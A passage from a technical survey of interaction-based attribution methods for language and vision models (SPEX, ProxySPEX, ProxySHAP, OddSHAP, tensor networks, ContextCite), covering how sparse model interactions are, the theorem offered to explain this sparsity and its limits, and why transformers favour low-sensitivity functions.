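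The measurements come from DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Neither model generates text, so the measurements do not directly establish hierarchy in large language models. ProxySPEX's good results on question answering with Llama models are indirect evidence that those models have the same structure.

The film review shows that hierarchy does not always hold. Its three largest coefficients belong to the pair "never, fails", the single word "impress", and all three words together. Neither "never" nor "fails" alone is among them, so the direct subset rate is only 1/9. Dividing the masks by "never" first explains only 1.4% of the variance, but then dividing them by "fails" raises the total to about 72%. The trees would still find the pair among three words, but among several hundred they could easily divide the masks by other words first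 and miss it.

Butler and colleagues tested an extreme case with an artificial score made from ten random sets of five words, with no effects for any smaller sets. Gradient-boosted trees, the best of the four kinds of stand-in model on hierarchical scores, performed poorly on it. SPEX does not use hierarchy, so it is the more natural choice for such a score if the budget allows.

A poor fit is easy to detect by testing the trees on masks that were not used to build them. If the trees predict the scores of these masks badly, the interactions read from the trees may not represent the model's behaviour.

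### How much ProxySPEX saves

Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to learn interactions of order 5 among 100 units, somewhat fewer than the 31,488 in the table above. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. Their experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for an input of 100 units. SPEX was competitive with simple single-unit scores only near the upper end of this range.

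The speedup was smaller, about 3 times for DistilBERT and 5 times for CLIP, because fitting the trees takes longer than decoding the sums. For the same number of masks, SPEX was often faster. The tenfold reduction in runs matters most when each run is slow. In an experiment on the internal parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one evaluation took about 1.7 seconds on an H100 processor, so 5,000 took about two and a half hours. Ten times as many would have taken about a day.

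Zhang and colleagues name SPEX and ProxySPEX as practical ways to extend their work on AND interactions to longer inputs. But both methods produce Fourier coefficients, so getting AND effects from them would still require the error-prone conversion described earlier.

### Reading other indices from the trees

ProxySPEX calculates Fourier coefficients first and converts them into whatever index the researcher wants. ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, skips the Fourier coefficients and calculates Shapley, Banzhaf and several other interaction indices directly from the leaves.

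Each leaf corresponds to a rule that keeps some words and masks others, and such a rule has simple AND effects. In the tree above, the leaf for "never" kept and "fails" masked predicts −1, so it contributes −1 to the AND effect of "never" and +1 to that of the pair. The four leaves contribute +0.5, +1, +1 and +1 to the pair's AND effect, for a total of +3.5, which equals the pair's Banzhaf interaction.

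A leaf can only contribute to combinations of words on the path to it. In a tree of depth 10, a path contains at most 45 pairs of words, but the Fourier calculation may have to handle 4¹⁰ (about a million) coefficients. ProxySPEX therefore has to limit the depth or discard terms, which makes its estimates less accurate.

On 54 datasets of tables, text, images, molecules and image-text pairs, ProxySHAP generally estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and other methods, often with squared error several orders of magnitude lower. It also handled more than 1,000 features. Many of the tabular tests favour it, because the model being explained was itself made of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP was still more accurate on other types of model, including neural networks.

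ProxySHAP can also add the correction for the surrogate's errors described earlier. With the correction, unlike with the trees alone, the estimates become exact if the researcher runs all 2ⁿ masks. For inputs of 30 or more units, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction only when the number of masks is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹ for interactions of order k. For 100 words, that means far more than 100 masks for pairs and far more than 10,000 for triples.

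In a test on CLIP with 60 to 72 image patches and words as units, the correction made the calculation take about ten times as long and did not improve the explanations. Tuning the trees was more useful and substantially reduced the error on several datasets, although searching for better settings takes considerable computation.

### Using interactions to improve single-word scores

Interactions can also help researchers who only want a Shapley value for each word. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use the fact that a unit's Shapley value depends only on Fourier coefficients of odd order:

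Shapley value of i = −2 × the sum of F(T)/|T| over all sets T of odd order that contain i.

For "never", this gives −2 × (−1/8 − 1/8) = +0.5, the value found earlier. The coefficient of "never, fails" accounts for 69% of the variance but does not affect the Shapley value of either word.

OddSHAP runs every mask together with its opposite, which swaps the kept and masked words. Half the difference between the two scores contains only odd-order terms. OddSHAP then uses ProxySPEX to select the strongest of these terms and fits them by regression, using about ten masks per term.

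With 10,000 masks, including interactions in the regression made the squared error of the Shapley values at least 6 times smaller, and 62 times smaller on a cancer dataset. The benefit was smaller on text. In the only language test, which used a DistilBERT classifier and 14 tokens, OddSHAP did about as well as an existing method that corrects the errors of a tree model.

OddSHAP has several weaknesses:

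- With fewer than ten masks per unit, there are too few data for the regression, and the method returns the trees' own Shapley values.
- Selecting too many interactions causes overfitting and makes the estimates worse.
- The running time grows with the cube of the number of masks unless the researcher caps the number of interactions.

One of the competing methods in this study treats all interactions of order 5 and above as zero. It was often the most accurate method on tree-based models, but its error was about 35 times that of OddSHAP on DistilBERT and about 40 times on an image model. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions of order 5 and above remain active in deep neural networks, and their estimates of how the variance divides among the orders support this. Assuming that all strong interactions involve only a few features can therefore cause large errors, even for a 14-token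 text.

### Compressing the table of scores

*Tensor networks* rely on a different assumption from sparsity. They replace the table of 2ⁿ scores with small arrays of numbers, one per unit, joined by links. To predict the score of a masked input, the method selects the part of each array for "kept" or "masked" and multiplies these parts together. The size of a link, called its *bond dimension*, limits how much the units on one side can influence the effects of those on the other.

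A tensor network can be compact even when every list of interactions is long. For example, if a score doubles for each of twenty words that is kept, a tensor network can store it exactly in forty numbers, with a 1 for each word when it is masked and a 2 when it is kept.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* fits a tensor network to a model's scores and calculates single-unit and pairwise indices from it. On tabular data, the method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than an established regression method, with similar accuracy. It needs more computation as the bond dimension grows, so it loses its advantage when the scores do not compress well.

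*TN-SHAP-G* adapts the approach to inputs that form a graph, such as molecules, by giving the network the same links as the graph. With as few as 50 model runs, its estimates reached a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact Shapley values, while sampling methods needed 10 to 100 times as many runs. Its estimates of pairwise interactions were less accurate in the baseline comparison described earlier.

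The saving depends on the network's links matching the real dependencies between units. If a table of scores has one group of units as rows and the rest as columns, its rank cannot exceed the product of the sizes (bond dimensions) of the links between the two groups. *TN-SHAP-G* shows that a chain generally needs links of size proportional to χ² to represent scores that a ring can represent with links of size χ.

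Text has no ready-made graph of this kind. The simplest network would be a chain in reading order, where an interaction between two distant sentences would have to pass through every link between them. If answering a question required combining those sentences, all of those links would have to be large, even if there were only one strong interaction. SPEX can represent that interaction with a few Fourier coefficients, wherever the sentences are.

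## How many interactions matter, and how much do they add to single-word scores?

SPEX and ProxySPEX work only if a small number of interactions account for most of the variation in a model's scores. On short inputs, researchers can check this by calculating every effect and counting the large ones.

### Counts for ten words

Ren and colleagues counted AND effects in three language models from 2022 and 2023. They took 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and chose ten words from each as units, which gives 1,024 possible effects per sentence. They called an effect *salient* if its absolute value was more than 5% of the largest in the same sentence.

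| Model | Average number of salient effects | Standard deviation | Average where the score rises steadily | Average for other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 52 | 29 | 43 |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 40 | 51 | 80 |
| Aquila-7B | 30 | 26 | 30 | 66 |

On average, fewer than 5% of the possible effects were salient, but the number varied widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation is nearly twice the average, so at least one sentence must have had more than 120 salient effects.

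The last two columns divide the sentences by whether the average score rises with each additional word kept, as the researchers' theory of sparsity assumes. Between 10% and 15% of the sentences broke this assumption, and they had a noticeably higher number of salient effects. Weighting the two groups by size gives averages of 30, 55 and 35, so the published averages in the second column appear to leave out the sentences that broke the assumption.

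Papers from 2026 give higher numbers because they also count OR effects. Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite 50 to 150 AND and OR effects as typical for one prompt. Lou and colleagues' own results fit this range. When they compared pairs of models on the same prompts, again with ten words as units, each model shared 2 to 22 salient effects with its partner and had 58 to 78 that its partner lacked.

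### What random scores would give

A count of 30 to 50 is hard to interpret without a benchmark. If the 1,024 scores were drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an AND effect of order k would have a standard deviation of √(2ᵏ) × σ, by the noise calculation given earlier.

The order-10 effect has a standard deviation of 32σ. Some of the ten order-9 effects and 45 order-8 effects will be well above their typical size. The largest effect is usually around 40σ, so the 5% threshold is about 2σ.

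| Order | Number of sets | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 2σ | Expected number above 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4σ | 16% | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.0σ | 32% | 14 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.8σ | 48% | 58 |
| 4 | 210 | 4.0σ | 62% | 130 |
| 5 | 252 | 5.7σ | 72% | 182 |
| 6 | 210 | 8.0σ | 80% | 169 |
| 7 | 120 | 11.3σ | 86% | 103 |
| 8 | 45 | 16.0σ | 90% | 41 |
| 9 | 10 | 22.6σ | 93% | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 32.0σ | 95% | 1 |

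Random scores would produce about 700 salient effects, or two thirds of the total. The three language models had between 29 and 51, so the threshold alone does not explain their sparsity.

Independent noise is a weak baseline, however, because masking one more word usually changes a model's score only a little, whereas independent random scores change sharply with every mask. The same network with random weights would be a better baseline, because its scores should also change gradually. Comparing against it would show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

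At the other extreme, a score that only added up ten word scores would have at most ten salient effects, while the real models have 30 to 50. A complete list of single words and pairs for ten words has 55 entries, so a typical list of salient effects is nearly as long. That is few compared with the 1,024 possible effects, but it is not a short explanation of a ten-word input.

### What changes the count

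The 5% threshold is a convention, and the count depends on it. Qin and colleagues use 10%, which would reduce the count in the random benchmark from about 700 to about 470.

Effects below the threshold can also matter when added together. Suppose the largest effect is 4 log-odds, so the threshold is 0.2, and 970 smaller effects have a typical size of 0.05 and random signs. On the full sentence, they would add up to roughly 0.05 × √970, or 1.6 log-odds. So counting the salient effects is informative only if those effects also reproduce the scores.

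Qin and colleagues ranked all the AND and OR effects by size on multiple-choice questions, kept the top 3% or 5%, and compared their sums with the model's scores on every masked version. The match was close. Their example question has nine words and four answer options, which gives 13 units and 16,384 possible effects, so the top 3% would still be about 490 effects.

Lou and colleagues show sparsity with a curve of effect sizes that falls sharply and then stays near zero. To draw it, they pool the effects from 20 prompts and divide them by the largest effect in the pool. A prompt with only fairly weak effects therefore seems to have almost no salient ones, even if its effects are all about equally strong. Ren and colleagues avoid this by dividing each prompt's effects by the largest effect in that prompt.

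The AND-OR procedure also creates some sparsity by itself, because it searches for the list with the smallest total effect. Ten words have 1,023 non-empty sets, each of which can have an AND effect and an OR effect, so the procedure can adjust 2,046 effects to match 1,023 scores (excluding the score for the fully masked input). By a standard result in linear programming, at least one list with the smallest total has no more than 1,023 non-zero effects, so at least half of the effects can be exactly zero even if the scores are random. The procedure may also alter each score slightly, which lets it remove more small effects. A fair benchmark for the 50 to 150 effects would be the number that remain when random scores go through the same procedure.

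Butler and colleagues needed about 200 Fourier coefficients for reviews of 256 to 512 words, which is less than one per word. For ten words, Ren and colleagues found several AND effects per word. The two results are compatible because the Fourier list only has to predict scores well on average over random masks, so it can leave out any word that hardly affects that average.

In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, SPEX found fewer Fourier terms in longer texts, with an average of 370 in film reviews of 8 to 15 words and 82 in reviews of more than 1,000 words. The lower count partly reflects terms that SPEX missed, since it reproduced nearly all the variance in the shortest reviews but only 71% in the longest. The classifier, DistilBERT, also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so many words in the longest reviews presumably had no influence.

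### How much variance single-unit scores miss

A model's score hardly varies between runs on the same text, so any variance that the best possible additive attribution fails to reproduce must come from interactions. Kang and colleagues fitted single-unit scores to between 16,000 and 43,000 masked versions of each input and tested them on 10,000 others, so their results give a good estimate of the share of variance due to interactions.

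They used three tasks:

- **Film reviews:** DistilBERT judges whether a review is positive, and the units are words.
- **DROP:** Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answers questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph, and the units are words.
- **HotpotQA:** the same Llama model answers questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the units are sentences.

On short inputs, they could also fit all interactions up to a chosen order. The table gives the R² of each fit. The single-unit column shows the better of LIME and Banzhaf values, and the next three columns show Faith-Banzhaf fits.

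| Task and length | Single units | Up to pairs | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
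| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.57 |

Interactions account for about 16% of the variance in the shortest film reviews and about 62% in the shortest HotpotQA inputs. In the reviews, pairs of words alone explain three quarters of the variance that single words miss. In HotpotQA, pairs of sentences explain only 40% of what single sentences miss, and including every combination of up to four sentences still leaves 16% of the variance unexplained.

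SPEX is not always the most accurate method. On three rows of the table, a complete low-order fit does slightly better, including both HotpotQA rows with more than 15 sentences. Its main advantage is that it still works when listing every pair or triple would take too long:

| Task and length | Single units | SPEX | Fourier terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
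| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 | 100 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.30 | 0.51 | 56 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.67 | 59 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 | 57 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

Kang and colleagues summarise the improvement as up to about 20%. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an assessment of several interpretability methods, repeats this figure for HotpotQA. The figure is a relative increase, from 0.53 to 0.63. The relative increase on DROP ranges from 9% to 100%, depending on text length.

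For the longest HotpotQA inputs, interactions account for about 47% of the variance, but SPEX improves on single-sentence scores by only 10 percentage points, so it misses most of the interaction effects. The missed effects may be too small and numerous to separate, or they may involve too many sentences.

SHAP does much worse than the other single-unit methods in the tables, with an R² of 0.62 on the shortest reviews and −17.31 on the longest. These scores are weak evidence about interactions, because the SHAP fit gives extra weight to nearly empty and nearly full inputs, which random masks seldom produce. LIME and Banzhaf values also ignore interactions, but they predict the model's output on randomly masked reviews far better, so they are the right baseline for measuring what interactions add.

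### Results with fewer masks

Butler and colleagues compared the methods on smaller budgets. Their baseline was the Lasso, which fits a sparse set of single-unit scores. They used 20 film reviews and 50 inputs from each of three other tasks: HotpotQA, DROP and matching images with captions. For an input of 100 units, their largest budget was about a sixth of the one Kang and colleagues used.

ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average than the single-unit scores, and the gap grew with the number of masks. The Lasso stopped improving once it had found the best single-unit scores, because it can't represent interactions no matter how many masks it uses.

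In Butler and colleagues' comparison, SPEX matched the Lasso only at the larger mask budgets. Kang and colleagues had reported that SPEX often still beat linear and second-order fits with a sixteenth of its usual number of masks. Their tests included many shorter inputs, which may explain part of the difference. Butler and colleagues' comparison is more relevant for a few thousand masks and a few hundred words, and in it ProxySPEX did best, followed by the Lasso and then SPEX.

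### Removing words and finding evidence

Both groups also tested whether interactions help find the units that matter most to a prediction. In this *removal test*, each method uses its surrogate to choose r units whose removal should change the score the most. The researchers then mask those units and measure how much the real model's score changes, as a fraction of the original.

In the invented film review, the full score is +2. Masking "impress" lowers it to 0, while masking either "never" or "fails" lowers it to −1, so removing one of those two words lowers the score most. But SHAP gives "impress" the highest score, so using SHAP to choose which word to remove would lead to the wrong choice. Using the best additive fit over all eight versions would lead to the same mistake.

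With its full budget, SPEX performed about as well as second-order methods on film reviews of 32 to 63 words and beat every other method on DROP and HotpotQA inputs of that length. On longer inputs, it beat all the single-unit methods. With the smaller budgets that Butler and colleagues used, it beat the Lasso only on film reviews. ProxySPEX beat the Lasso on all four tasks, and the units it chose changed the output over 20% more.

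HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. For the ten strongest interactions from each method, Kang and colleagues calculated the average share of sentences that were labelled. SPEX had a higher share than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap at every number of masks tested. In one input of 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

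That example is striking, but the overall measure is weaker evidence. It gives a full score for finding two labelled sentences even when the answer needs three, so a method can score well without finding the complete combination. The comparison also leaves out single-sentence scores, which might identify the labelled sentences just as well. The labels mark the sentences a person would need to answer the question, but the model might use only one of them or rely on what it learned in training.

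A more accurate surrogate can be harder to understand. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* notes that researchers still find complex combinations of words or phrases difficult to interpret. Both SPEX papers acknowledge the same problem.

### Where a linear surrogate predicted well

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about single-unit scores. Its method identifies which sentences of a supplied text led a model to write a particular statement. It deletes about half of the sentences at random, calculates the log-odds of the original response, and repeats this a few dozen times. It then fits one score per sentence with the Lasso.

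In their main example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. When sentences were deleted at random, the response's log-odds formed four clusters, depending on which of the two remained. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone, so a linear surrogate predicted the log-odds well.

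The surrogate needed only 32 masked versions of the text, about a thousandth of the number SPEX uses for an input of that size. This was enough because few sentences have much effect on their own. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a sentence relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by at least a factor of two, and few sentences met this condition in either news summarisation or question answering, even in long texts. When only a few of the 98 sentences have non-zero scores, the Lasso can find them with fewer masks than sentences, whereas ordinary regression has too little data. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same surrogate for individual tokens and gives the same reason for its efficiency.

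Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested their method on HotpotQA, and much of the apparent conflict between the two lines of research comes from what they measure. *ContextCite* reports, among other measures, the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, which is high if the surrogate puts the masked versions in roughly the right order. For a best linear fit, an R² of 0.53 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.73, so a surrogate can rank versions fairly well while missing almost half the variance.

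The set-ups differ too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete sentences and use log-odds, while Kang and colleagues insert an unknown-word token and use the average log probability. The *ContextCite* baselines were other single-sentence scores, based on attention weights, gradients or the removal of one sentence at a time. Outperforming them shows that a linear surrogate is a good way to score sentences, but not that interactions would add nothing.

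A good linear fit is also weaker evidence against interactions than it appears. Suppose a score is 1 if two particular sentences are both present and 0 otherwise, so neither has any effect alone. The best linear fit still accounts for two thirds of the variance, because each sentence raises the score on average. If the rule needs three sentences, the linear fit accounts for 43%. This is within the range of 38% to 53% that Kang and colleagues found for HotpotQA, where three sentences are enough to answer any question, although many other patterns would give similar figures.

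### When single-unit scores are enough

Single-unit scores also work poorly on long texts for a reason unrelated to interactions. *Focus-LIME* (2026) tested LIME on two datasets of long documents and found that it failed to identify the decisive passages because the credit was spread over too many units. Varying a smaller set of units and leaving the rest in place made the explanations much more faithful, even though the scores were still linear. When single-unit scores fail, fewer units or more masks are therefore worth trying before adding interactions.

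The simplest way to test whether interactions matter is to fit single-unit scores and calculate their R² on new masks. If R² is 0.95, interactions can add at most 0.05 on those masks. If R² is 0.5, either interactions matter or the scores were fit on too few masks. Running more masks can distinguish these cases, because R² will keep rising if the fit was limited by data.

The right choice also depends on the question. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing any one passage can use *leave-one-out* scores, which measure that directly. In the film review, these scores are 3 for "never", 3 for "fails" and 2 for "impress", so they would pass the removal test that SHAP failed. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model runs are needed to estimate all of these scores at once.

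Leave-one-out scores fail when several passages contain the same information. If two sentences both state the answer, removing either one changes little, so both scores are close to zero, even though removing both could change the model's answer completely. An interaction is needed to represent this redundancy, just as it is when an answer depends on two facts together.

### Which models researchers have tested

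Most of these results come from small open models. Ren and colleagues studied models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Lou and colleagues tested newer models from 2024 and 2025, such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but none above about 14 billion. Qin and colleagues covered 50 open models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-72B from 2024.

The accuracy tests used even smaller models. Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Butler and colleagues report using 8-billion-parameter Llama models for HotpotQA and DROP in their main text, but the 3-billion-parameter model for both in their appendix.

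The only closed model in these experiments is GPT-4o mini, from 2024. Kang and colleagues explained its answer to one true-or-false puzzle but did not measure how many interactions it uses or how well single-word scores would predict its output. Lou and colleagues left out larger and closed models because of the cost of running them on so many masked prompts.

Results from small open models may not hold for larger or closed models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested when an open model can explain the behaviour of a closed one. It found that attention patterns become more alike across model sizes, but this similarity does not guarantee that the models use their inputs in the same way. A larger model might need fewer interactions because it recognises an answer more directly, or it might need more interactions because it combines more of the evidence.

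## Why would a few interactions outweigh all the others?

Part of the reason is that only a limited number of interactions can be large. By Parseval's identity, the squared Fourier coefficients add up to ‖v‖², the average squared score over all masks. If K coefficients have a size of at least ε, their squares add up to at least Kε², so K is at most ‖v‖²/ε². In the film review, ‖v‖² is 72/64, so at most one coefficient can be as large as 7/8. If ε is a tenth of the root-mean-square score, at most 100 coefficients can reach it, however long the text is.

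This limit holds for every score function, including a random one, so it explains why there are few strong terms but not why the many weak terms add up to so little. If the scores of a ten-word text were independent random numbers, the 100 largest of its 1,024 Fourier coefficients would account for only about 43% of the variance, and reaching 90% would take about 455. Each extra word would double that number. Yet Butler and colleagues needed only about 200 coefficients for reviews of 256 to 512 words. The weak terms sometimes add up to more, however, since SPEX missed most of the interaction effects in the longest HotpotQA inputs.

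AND effects have no such automatic limit, because their squares do not add up to a fixed total. For example, the AND effects of a parity function are all large. Finding only 30 to 50 strong AND effects in a ten-word input therefore needs a separate explanation.

### Three conditions for sparse AND effects

Ren and colleagues offer one in the form of a theorem. It concerns the score after subtracting the score of the fully masked input. Let ū(m) be the average of this difference over all masks that keep exactly m of the n words. The theorem has three conditions:

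1. **No very high orders:** every AND effect above some order M is zero, where M is less than n.
2. **Monotonicity:** ū(m) never falls as m rises.
3. **Gradual decline:** if m′ is smaller than m, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ × ū(m), for some positive number p.

Ren and colleagues defend the first condition with the example of an AND effect among 100 words, which would disappear if any one of them were masked. They regard such a fragile pattern as overfitting and argue that a network would seldom learn it. They defend the other two conditions on the grounds that models often have to handle partly hidden inputs. A well-trained model should become more confident as it sees more of the input and not lose nearly all its confidence when a little is missing.

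The exponent p controls how quickly confidence may fall as words are removed. When half the words are kept, at least 50% of the average score must remain if p is 1, and at least 35% if p is 1.5. If p is 10, only 0.1% must remain, so the condition restricts very little.

None of the conditions concerns the network's architecture. Ren and colleagues conclude that a task produces sparse interactions whenever it requires smooth behaviour on masked inputs, and that the sparsity does not come from the network's design or from sparse weights.

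### From average scores to a number of effects

The proof begins with the average scores. An order-k effect contributes to a masked input only if all k of its words are kept. For a random choice of m words out of n, the probability of this is C(m, k)/C(n, k). If A(k) is the sum of all order-k effects, with their signs, then

ū(m) = the sum, over k from 1 to M, of A(k) × C(m, k)/C(n, k).

The second and third conditions restrict these averages. Since ū(0) is zero, monotonicity means that no average is negative. Setting m′ = 1 in the third condition gives an upper limit, so

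0 ≤ ū(m) ≤ mᵖ × ū(1).

The averages for the M + 1 largest values of m determine all the sums A(1) to A(M). The sums can be much larger than the averages only if sums of different orders offset each other. The theorem limits A(k) to roughly ū(1) × nᵖ⁺ᵟ, where δ allows for this offsetting.

The last step turns a sum into a count. Positive and negative effects of the same order may cancel, so Ren and colleagues define η(k) as A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute order-k effects. If R effects of order k have a size of at least τ, their absolute sum is at least Rτ. Therefore

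R ≤ |A(k)|/(τ × |η(k)|), or roughly ū(1) × nᵖ⁺ᵟ/(τ × |η(k)|).

If the exponent is 2 and the other quantities stay fixed, doubling the number of words from 10 to 20 multiplies the bound by four, while the number of possible combinations rises from about a thousand to more than a million. The theorem supports sparsity because the bound grows polynomially and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

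Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on the same three language models and SQuAD sentences in which they had counted salient effects. The average value of p was between about 0.9 and 1.5. They set M to 9 and calculated the bound for each sentence:

| Model | Sentences meeting condition 2 | Average bound | Average observed count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 198 | 29 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 293 | 51 |
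| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 184 | 30 |

The observed counts are about a sixth of the bounds. The result was similar for a small network trained on tabular data about television news, with a bound of 229 and a count of 54.

### How much the theorem explains

The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bound on the count holds for any list of numbers. By the definition of η, |A(k)|/|η(k)| is the sum of the absolute order-k effects, and a list whose absolute values sum to T can't contain more than T/τ entries with absolute value τ or more. With a threshold of 5% of the largest effect, a bound of 184 to 293 means that the total absolute effect is about 9 to 15 times the largest single effect. That total is calculated from the measured effects, not predicted from the three conditions.

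To predict sparsity, the theorem needs |η| to be large enough and δ to be small, and the conditions guarantee neither.

Cancellation occurs even in the invented film review, where the three pairs have AND effects of +2, −1 and −1. These sum to zero, so η for pairs is zero and the bound is infinite. In a ten-word text, if all 252 order-5 effects had the same size and random signs, their sum would typically be about 16 times the size of one effect. |η| would then be about 1/16, making the bound 16 times weaker than it would be without cancellation.

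Ren and colleagues acknowledge this case and reply that the bound remains far below the number of possible combinations unless |η| is exponentially small. But with random signs, |η| is about 1 over the square root of the number of order-k sets, which shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer for orders near n/2.

The problem with δ is easiest to see in an OR rule. Suppose a score is 1 when at least one of nine words is present, and a tenth word has no effect. This meets all three conditions:

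- No effect involves all ten words, so M can be 9.
- ū(1) is 0.9 and every later average is 1, so the average never falls.
- The third condition holds with p ≈ 0.15.

All effects of the same order also have the same sign, so |η| is 1. Yet all 511 combinations of the nine words are salient, each with an AND effect of +1 or −1. The sums for successive orders are 9, −36, 84, −126 and so on, which nearly cancel. The theorem still holds because δ rises to about 2, but it no longer implies that there are few effects.

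The first condition also excludes very little in these experiments. With M = 9 and n = 10, it rules out only one combination, the set of all ten words. It would remove one of the roughly 700 salient effects that random scores would produce.

Ren and colleagues have better evidence that high-order effects are weak, since they measured the effects at each order directly and found the high-order ones close to zero. But they first applied Li and Zhang's noise correction, which let each score change by up to 4% of the difference between the full and fully masked scores. Computing an order-10 effect means adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so the corrections could change it by up to 41 times that difference. Some of the weakness at high orders may come from the correction.

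The choice of sentences also helps meet the second condition. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences where the model predicted a stop word such as "the", and those where the full input raised the log-odds over the fully masked input by less than 1, 2 or 3, depending on the model. In every remaining sentence, the average score was therefore higher for the full input than for the fully masked one, which makes a steady rise more likely.

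Sparsity does not require monotonicity either. The sentences that violated monotonicity had more salient effects than the others, but these were still a small share of the 1,024 possible effects.

### The exceptions

Ren and colleagues describe five kinds of score that need not have sparse interactions, two of which involve parity. In the first of these two, the score itself switches between +1 and −1 depending on whether the number of kept words is odd or even, so the average score cannot rise steadily. They set this case aside because it contains no pattern that a classifier would normally use.

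The second task is to judge whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A small network was trained on 1,000 random sequences of ten digits until it classified all of them correctly. Its values of p were between 9.9 and 19.7. When p is this large, the third condition rules out very little, because it allows the average score to fall to 0.1% of its original value or less when half the digits are kept.

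The invented film review, with its double negative, comes close to this exception. Its average score is 0 with no words, −1/3 with one, −2/3 with two and +2 with all three. The average falls twice before it rises, which breaks the second condition.

Another exception is a periodic score, such as the sine of a sum over the kept words, when each word adds about 60 degrees or more to the sum. If every word adds an angle θ, an order-k effect can be no larger than (2 sin(θ/2))ᵏ. At 90 degrees per word, the effects grow with order and reach a size of 32 at order 10. At 10 degrees, each extra word reduces the limit to about a sixth of its previous value, so only the lowest orders matter.

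Wide OR rules are the exception most likely to matter for ordinary text. Ren and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches. They argue that such a rule breaks the first condition, and that researchers can treat it as a single concept and remove it before counting. However, the nine-word rule above shows that an OR rule can also satisfy the condition. Treating an OR rule as one concept is reasonable, and an OR interaction does this, but the list is then sparse because the researcher has added a type of interaction that suits the rule.

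The last exception is random noise in the scores, for which the proposed remedy is the noise correction described above.

### Transformers and functions that change little

Other research suggests that sparsity comes partly from the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Functions whose output depends on every part of the input at once are hard for transformers to learn. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this in terms of *sensitivity*. For a function with two possible outputs, the sensitivity at one input is the number of positions where a single change would flip the output. *Average sensitivity* is the mean over all inputs.

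Parity on n bits has an average sensitivity of n, because changing any bit changes the answer. A function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. The average sensitivity of a majority vote grows as √n.

Their explanation begins with attention, which takes a weighted average of information from all positions. In a long input of n positions, changing one position usually changes this average by only about 1/n. A transformer can magnify a small difference through *layer normalisation*, which divides the numbers at each position by their spread. The magnification is enormous when the spread is close to zero. A transformer that computes parity on long inputs must rely on this magnification or on very large weights.

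The magnification is fragile because a slight change in the weights changes the spread. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a function's average sensitivity grows in proportion to input length, even tiny random changes to the weights that compute it substantially alter the predictions on long inputs. Those weights are therefore surrounded by settings that compute something else, which makes them hard to find through training.

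They tested this by training transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The solutions for parity became more fragile as the inputs got longer, while those for the first bit, the majority and the mean were far more stable. In another experiment, they drew random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The transformers generalized to the remaining inputs with functions less sensitive than the true ones, and smaller training sets led to lower sensitivity.

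### From low sensitivity to low order

Low sensitivity limits the order of the Fourier terms. As with the flips in SPEX, restoring or masking word i reverses the sign of every term whose set contains i. The resulting change in the score is therefore twice the combined contribution of the terms that contain i. By Parseval's identity, the average squared change is

4 × the sum of F(T)² over all sets T that contain i.

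Hahn and Rofin define the sensitivity of a numerical score as a quarter of the squared changes, added up over all positions. A set of k words contains k positions, so its squared coefficient enters this total k times:

average sensitivity = the sum of |T| × F(T)² over all sets T.

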